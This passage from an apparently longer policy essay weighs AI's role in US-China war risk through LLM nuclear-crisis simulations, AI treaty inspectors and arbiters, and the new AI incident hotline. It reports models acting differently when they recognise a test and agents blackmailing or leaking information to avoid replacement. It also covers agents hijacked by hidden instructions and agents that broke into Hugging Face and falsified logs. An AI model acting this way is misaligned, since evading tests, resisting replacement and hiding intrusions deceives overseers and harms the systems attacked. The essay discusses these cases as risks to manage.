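It is harder to know whether an agent follows the reasoning it writes down. When Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested language models on customary international law, the models described the right method but did not use it. They relied on sources such as reports by nonprofits instead of evidence of what states do and believe the law requires of them. A government that checked an agent's written reasoning could therefore be reassured by an explanation that had little to do with the agent's decision. *Mind The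 Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap here, because the proposal assumes that an agent can reflect on the law and then decide to refuse. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an agent that passed every inspection might still break the treaty in a crisis.

An AI arbiter, which Cotton-Barratt also suggests, would have a larger role. It could, for example, judge whether a state had broken its promise of restraint and then release or destroy chips the state had left as a deposit. A dominant state could ignore an arbiter that controlled nothing important, but if the arbiter controlled weapons, a mistake or hack could be catastrophic. Chip deposits may be a reasonable place to start, because an error would be expensive but would not kill anyone.

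### AI advice in a crisis

Better analysis could help leaders avoid starting a war by mistake, if it is reliable in the situations where people most often go wrong. Payne's study is one of the more detailed tests of this. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the crisis, forecast their opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew that this was an accident.

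The models behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

The win figures exclude the three games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of all games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Three moves by the models ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into a full nuclear attack.

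The models' forecasts are the most relevant result for anyone who wants AI to correct leaders' mistakes. On Payne's scale of actions, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of only 85 points in games without a deadline. But in one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. A declining state that sees its last chance to act resembles a player facing a deadline, so an adviser that is usually accurate could fail when a preventive war is most likely.

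Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. There were also few games, and the rules rewarded victory in a way that real politics does not.

Jensen and colleagues used a much larger but simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models each answered thousands of variations five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model.

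These figures look far more reassuring than Payne's, partly because they are measured per answer rather than per game. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between the models and the pressure of playing against an opponent over many turns.

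The answers were also inconsistent. All five models agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes did not. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in military doctrine.

The language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of an escalating crisis and varied only the language. In the game, launching a nuclear weapon was always the winning move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, so two governments that consulted the same model in different languages might get conflicting advice.

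Older experiments also gave reasons for caution. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now out of date, and none of these experiments shows what a government would do with the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice format left out options such as holding private talks or requesting more information.

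The evidence is a good reason not to rely on a general-purpose chatbot in a nuclear crisis, but we can infer much less from it about a specialised tool that trained staff use in calmer times to test their assumptions. A government could ask several models the same question many times, in different words. If the answers varied widely, officials would at least know not to rely on any single answer.

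### Suspicion, misuse and delay

Each government may suspect that the other has secretly made a shared AI system favour its side. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that developers can influence a model's legal judgements through extra training, secret instructions or filters on its answers. Publishing the instructions would help only if each government could also confirm that the other was using them.

An inspector can still prevent a war if the suspicion that it is rigged is not too strong. In the worked example, the falling state attacks if it thinks its rival's breakthrough is more than about 44% likely. If its estimate starts at 60% and an inspector that is right nine times in ten finds no sign of a breakthrough, the estimate drops to 14%. If the state also thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has rigged the inspector to give this answer whatever it finds, the estimate drops only to 37%,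 still below the threshold for attack. If it thinks rigging is more than about 45% likely, the inspection no longer prevents an attack.

An AI system might also act against both governments' wishes. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct orders not to. Outsiders can also hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. These are strong reasons to limit an inspector to a few fixed answers and to give an arbiter very little power at first.

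Many of the same abilities are useful for spying and propaganda. Cotton-Barratt points out that AI could reduce uncertainty between rivals by making espionage easier, or increase it by making secrets easier to protect. Espionage might prevent a mistaken attack by showing how advanced a rival is, but it could also shift the balance of power if it is used to steal the rival's technology. AI that can calm national pride can also inflame it, and a government preparing for war would have little reason to use it for calming.

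Even if the tools arrive after the danger has begun to grow, as Cotton-Barratt expects, a state might hold off an attack if it could reasonably hope that they would be ready in time. In the worked example, the falling state needed to be only about 22% confident that a promise of half the future would be kept, so a one-in-four chance of a reliable enforcement system before the breakthrough could be enough. A state that feared betrayal much more than defeat would need a much higher chance.

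### Deals that could end rivalry permanently

AI enforcement could in theory end military competition between states. The American states created a federal government with power over all of them, but rival great powers have never had an enforcer they would all trust with their weapons. An AI system might fill that role if it could follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee.

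The rivals' AI systems might help build such an enforcer, for example by training it together and examining each other's weights. Leaders would not need to trust it completely, because by then AI might already run much of their economies and armed forces, and even an imperfect agreement could look better than fighting or falling far behind. One successful agreement might lead to others, until no government had independent means of waging war.

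The result could be peaceful but terrible, since it would reflect who held power when the governments made the deal, and there might never be anyone strong enough to change it. If the AI systems served particular leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and leave everyone else with nothing.

It is also doubtful that higher stakes would push governments towards a deal. A government that could not bear the risk of losing forever might attack while it still had the chance. AI would have to improve cooperation faster than it increased the danger of one side taking everything, and current experiments give little reason to be confident that it will. Permanent terms would also give each side more reason to hold out for better ones. Governments could begin with agreements that expire after a few years, which would let them correct mistakes. But a state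 that had grown stronger in the meantime could demand better terms for renewal, and its rival would know this from the start.

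## Talks and warning channels between governments

Governments can hold talks long before anyone trusts an AI system to negotiate or enforce a deal for them. Talks help most directly by correcting mistaken beliefs. A leader may drop a plan for war after learning that an apparent attack was a malfunction, or that a rival's new system is weaker than feared.

Talking does less to solve the problem of private information, because a government that wants something from the conversation has reason to mislead. Suppose an AI agent from a rival's laboratory breaks into a network that supports nuclear command, and the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival ordered it. If the rival calls and says only that it was an accident, the estimate stays at 50%, since a guilty government would say the same. But the rival could also hand over records of what the agent did. If an innocent government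 could always do this, and a guilty one could fake convincing records only one time in five, the records would lower the victim's estimate to about 17%.

Talks alone don't solve the commitment problem, since an honest conversation might only confirm that the declining state can expect nothing after its rival's breakthrough. But they can lead to sharing agreements and inspections, which do address the problem, and they give a rival some weak evidence of restraint.

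### Informing the people who decide

Two of Cotton-Barratt's proposals, providing expert analysis to leaders and framing AI as a shared problem, depend on changing what leaders believe. When a reader objected that such efforts often achieve little, Cotton-Barratt replied that few people need persuading in this case.

Events in September 2026 give his answer some support. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and several company leaders called for tighter control of AI. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump at first dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state media called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. The two countries' presidents still agreed to regular talks on AI before the end of the month.

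The warnings probably deserve only part of the credit, because the two governments had already decided to hold talks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The episode also shows how easily each side can mistake an honest warning for a trick by the other. Beijing has little reason to believe an American company about the dangers of catching up with it. An assessment written jointly by Chinese and American specialists would be harder for either government to dismiss.

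Treating AI as a shared problem works best for dangers that neither government wants, such as accidents, terrorism and loss of control. It works poorly for the question of who will lead, and a government can sincerely want help preventing accidents while it keeps racing. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could guard together against the misuse of AI, and in November Trump said it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". But Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation to hold the technology back, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

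Talks that need to persuade only a few people also produce fragile results. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, and a fast AI transition could last longer than that.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Fudan University traces the official U.S.-China dialogue on AI to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations first met in May 2024, seemingly with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage the technology's risks. China saw them more as part of stabilizing the whole relationship, much as it had seen talks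 on climate.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither was known to want otherwise, and they set up no way to verify the commitment. It may still help officials who oppose automated launch systems, because they can point to a public commitment by their own president. But the statement leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover AI systems that might warn a president of incoming missiles, and a false warning could lead a human to make the wrong decision.

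Official contact on AI then lapsed. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The talks were preparation for Xi's state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own version of what the two had agreed.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
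| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The dates hardly differ, although a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. The names for the technology differ more. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing kept writing "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House uses its term for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing today. The difference could cause trouble later if one government insisted that the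 channel was only for the most powerful systems.

China's foreign ministry also announced that the Chinese and US armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a confrontation over Taiwan, this memorandum could matter more than a channel for AI incidents, because the officers in charge of nearby ships and aircraft would be the ones who needed to talk.

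#### The November meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would move forward when the presidents met in Shenzhen the following week, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quoted his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

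Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, as both texts had promised. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, but did not mention a separate session of the dialogue, any exchange of testing methods, or a working incident channel. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met.

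If Bessent's account is accurate, the new pledge goes well beyond the 2024 one because it covers all major military action, not only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds is "involved", and it is unclear whether a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is taking major action. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, which could apply to chatbots as well as weapons.

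Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that competition did not affect the military pledge. He may be right about a pledge that requires so little. A more demanding agreement would be harder to separate from the competition, because Beijing could reasonably ask why it should share its testing methods with a government that was trying to slow it down.

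Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September agreement might already be near the limit of what the United States and China could agree to. In his view, cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

### Which incidents count, who reports them and how fast

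A warning channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to use it for, or what each government would have to tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

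The experts VOA interviewed had different views on which AI incidents would call for a warning to the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a government should give notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's rule would produce many more alerts, some of them before any harm was done. Governments would accept Chan's threshold more easily, but the warning might come too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

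Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that has lost control of a system wants its rival to know that it meant no harm, while one that has launched an attack has reason to stay silent or lie. She added that news of anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

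Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and some technical staff to handle the reports. Even a company that wanted to report promptly might not be able to. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company didn't realize until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It could have met a 24-hour reporting deadline only if the 24 hours began when it found out. Had the target been a Chinese military network, Beijing would have spent a week deciding what to do before anyone in Washington could explain the attack.

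A useful warning can also give away secrets. To explain how hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack, the American government would have to reveal that an American company had agents able to do it. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides protect sensitive information. A government could first report only that a system had escaped control, that nobody had ordered it to attack, and which networks it might reach. It could send details later, once officials had decided what was safe to share.

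A channel between two countries would also miss some incidents. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. If such an agent broke into the systems of an American or Chinese ally, the ally might hear about it late or not at all, and could decide for itself who was to blame.

### The record of hotlines

The best-known hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the American and Soviet governments agreed to install a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Operators on both sides tested it every hour.

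The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an intervention in the war. An AI incident channel should do something similar. It should let a government that has done something innocent but threatening in appearance explain it before the other side reacts.

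The hotline between Washington and Moscow could not resolve conflicts between the superpowers' aims. In December 1979 President Carter used it to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw its troops from Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, and the troops stayed for nine years.

Communication between Washington and Beijing has failed in past crises because Chinese officials did not take American calls. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. American diplomats and commanders called senior Chinese officials, but for hours nobody answered, although the two governments had agreed three years earlier to set up a direct line between their presidents. In February 2023, after the United States shot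 down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

Equipment was not the problem in either case. An official who answers the phone before the leadership has agreed on a position may say the wrong thing, and a government that feels wronged may refuse to talk in protest. Neither crisis led to fighting, which suggests that governments can avoid war without talking when events move slowly. An AI system spreading through military networks would leave them much less time.

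The new channel might work better if answering it committed neither government to anything. Technical staff could have standing permission to acknowledge every alert within minutes and to pass on basic facts without accepting blame. Frequent tests and small, routine notices would make using the channel more ordinary for both sides, and a missed test would reveal a fault before a crisis. But if Beijing still refuses talks to show displeasure, it could tell those staff to stop answering too.

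### Would faster development make matters clearer?

Talks and warning channels reduce uncertainty gradually. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is the main danger, and that faster development of AGI could shorten the period of uncertainty. She expects the riskiest time to be before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Each then assumes the worst and may decide to strike before it falls behind. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba.

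Her proposal also assumes enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress through published test results and the size and energy use of data centres. She thinks AGI, once it exists, could help leaders foresee how a blockade or a round of sanctions would look to the other side. Governments and companies would each build their own forecasting systems but agree on common formats and tests, so that rivals might at least reach similar conclusions about the consequences of a risky move.

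Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage, and that shared systems could spread the same mistake to everyone who relies on them. A harder problem is that racing may not produce the openness her argument needs, because companies and governments trying to win have more reason to hide their best work. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security.

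The case for speeding up AI development also depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. Kreps puts AGI 15 to 30 years away, and decades of suspicion would give governments many chances to miscalculate. Brundage, writing in 2025, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, speeding up would remove little uncertainty and make the shift in power more sudden. Sudden shifts are the most likely to cause war, so in that case speeding up would worsen the commitment problem in order to relieve the problem of private information.

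Clarity can also be dangerous, because it may reveal that one side is ahead. Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and that fear of a coming breakthrough could prompt an attack whether or not the breakthrough is real. During the Cold War, for example, the American official Roswell Gilpatric announced in October 1961 that the United States had far more nuclear strength than the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs had shown how few long-range missiles the Soviets had. Americans who had feared a "missile gap" could relax, but Khrushchev now knew that his weakness was public, and historians often list this among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

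In the worked example, whether better information helps depends on the 44% threshold for an attack. Suppose better information would move the falling state's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough to either 90% or 10%.

| Estimate before | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Keeps the peace | Attacks one time in four |
| 50% | Attacks | Attacks half the time |

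Openness calms a government that is already frightened enough to attack, but it can make a relaxed one dangerous. Since Beijing does not yet seem to regard superintelligence as decisive, a sudden demonstration of a large American lead could do more harm than good. But China may discover the lead even if the United States tries to hide it, and the shock would be greater if it came late. A government that expects to pull ahead would therefore do better to let its rival learn this gradually, and to have an offer of shared power or a credible promise of restraint ready when the rival finds out.
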